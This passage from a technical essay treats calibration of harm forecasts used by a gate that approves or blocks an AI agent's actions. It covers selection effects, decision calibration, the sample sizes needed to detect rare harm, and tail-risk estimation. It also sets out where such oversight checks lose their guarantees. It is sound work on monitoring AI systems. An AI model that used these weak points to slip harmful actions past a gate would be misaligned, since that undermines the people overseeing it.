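Forecasts of harm can be right on average but wrong for the actions that get approved. Suppose each of 1,000 actions has a 5% chance of causing harm, but the forecaster gives half of them 2% and the other half 8%. The average forecast is correct, but a gate with a 3% limit approves the first half, and about 5% of those actions cause harm, two and a half times the forecast.

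If the forecasts are calibrated at every value and the gate uses only those forecasts, the forecasts for approved actions will be calibrated too. This no longer holds if something else affects which actions run, such as a system that picks the plan with the highest P(S).

*CASEL* (2026), a method that runs low-risk tool calls directly and intervenes on others, calculates an upper bound on the harm among the calls it runs directly. The bound applies to those calls as a whole, not to a smaller selection of them, which could contain most of the harm. The proof also requires independent records, so calibration uses only one from each run. For example, 500 runs of 40 actions each provide 500 records for this check, not 20,000.

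A small calibration set can leave no usable limit on predicted harm. *Look Before You Restore* (2026) looked for such limits for the steps of an image-restoration agent, using five calibration sets of 215 to 229 steps. In one set, no limit qualified, even though the permitted harm rate was 25%.

### Calibration for the decision at stake

The strictest standard is distribution calibration, which requires each outcome to occur as often as predicted among all runs that receive the same four probabilities. If the forecaster rounds to the nearest 10%, there are 286 possible forecasts, so checking each one on 100 runs would take 28,600 runs. Rounding to the nearest 5% raises the number of possible forecasts to 1,771.

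Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, propose a weaker standard called decision calibration. It requires only that, for a chosen set of values and decision rules,

average predicted value of the decisions = average realized value of the decisions

Suppose the staff require a score of at least 1 and use the values that make k equal to −30, so A is worth 3 and B is worth 0. The forecaster that confuses the repairs predicts 0 for A and 3 for B. The gate blocks A and approves B, which scores 0 instead of the predicted 3, so the forecaster fails the check.

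If k is zero, both repairs are worth 3 and the same forecaster passes, because its mistake doesn't affect the scores. It also passes if k is −30 but the staff require a score of only 0. The gate then approves both repairs, and their average score is 1.5, as predicted. The check therefore detects errors in the joint probability only when they matter for the decision.

The guarantee has two parts. First, the staff know in advance what their decisions will be worth on average. Second, they can't do better by acting on the same forecasts as if they held other values in the chosen set. If blocking an action is always worth 0, they can check the first part using only approved actions. Checking the second part also requires outcomes for actions that the gate blocked, which are much harder to get.

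A forecaster that passes for one set of values may fail for another, so the staff have to check again if they lower the value of a harmful success from −40 to −70. Zhao, Kim and colleagues also stress that the guarantee is about averages and doesn't apply to individual decisions. Calibrating for every possible set of values at once can take too much computation when there are many outcome classes, according to *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024), but a gate has only four classes.

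### When harm is too rare to plot

A calibration plot sorts forecasts into groups and compares the predicted rate with the actual rate in each. If harm occurs in 1% of 1,000 runs, dividing the runs into ten groups leaves an average of one harmful run in each. If one group has 200 runs, each with a 0.5% forecast of harm, the chance of seeing no harm in that group is 37% if the forecast is right and still 13% if the true rate is twice as high.

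If the forecast rate is 0.5% and the true rate is 1%, it takes about 1,800 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting the same difference in P(H given failure) takes about 1,800 failures, or about 9,000 runs if the agent succeeds 80% of the time.

With less data, they can compare totals. If the forecast probabilities of harm over 5,000 runs add up to 25 and the staff find 50 harmful runs, the forecaster clearly underestimates harm. A matching total is weaker evidence, because errors for different actions can cancel out, as they did for the two repairs.

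Researchers have also tried to extrapolate to risks too rare to count. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the chance of a harmful answer for each of many queries, then uses these estimates to forecast the highest risk among new queries. If 99.9% of queries have a risk below some threshold, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries exceeds it, assuming the new queries resemble the old ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) makes similar forecasts and suggests updating them as new evidence arrives during deployment. Both methods predict only how often a model gives a harmful answer, so a gate that used them would still need separate evidence about how often those harms accompany success.
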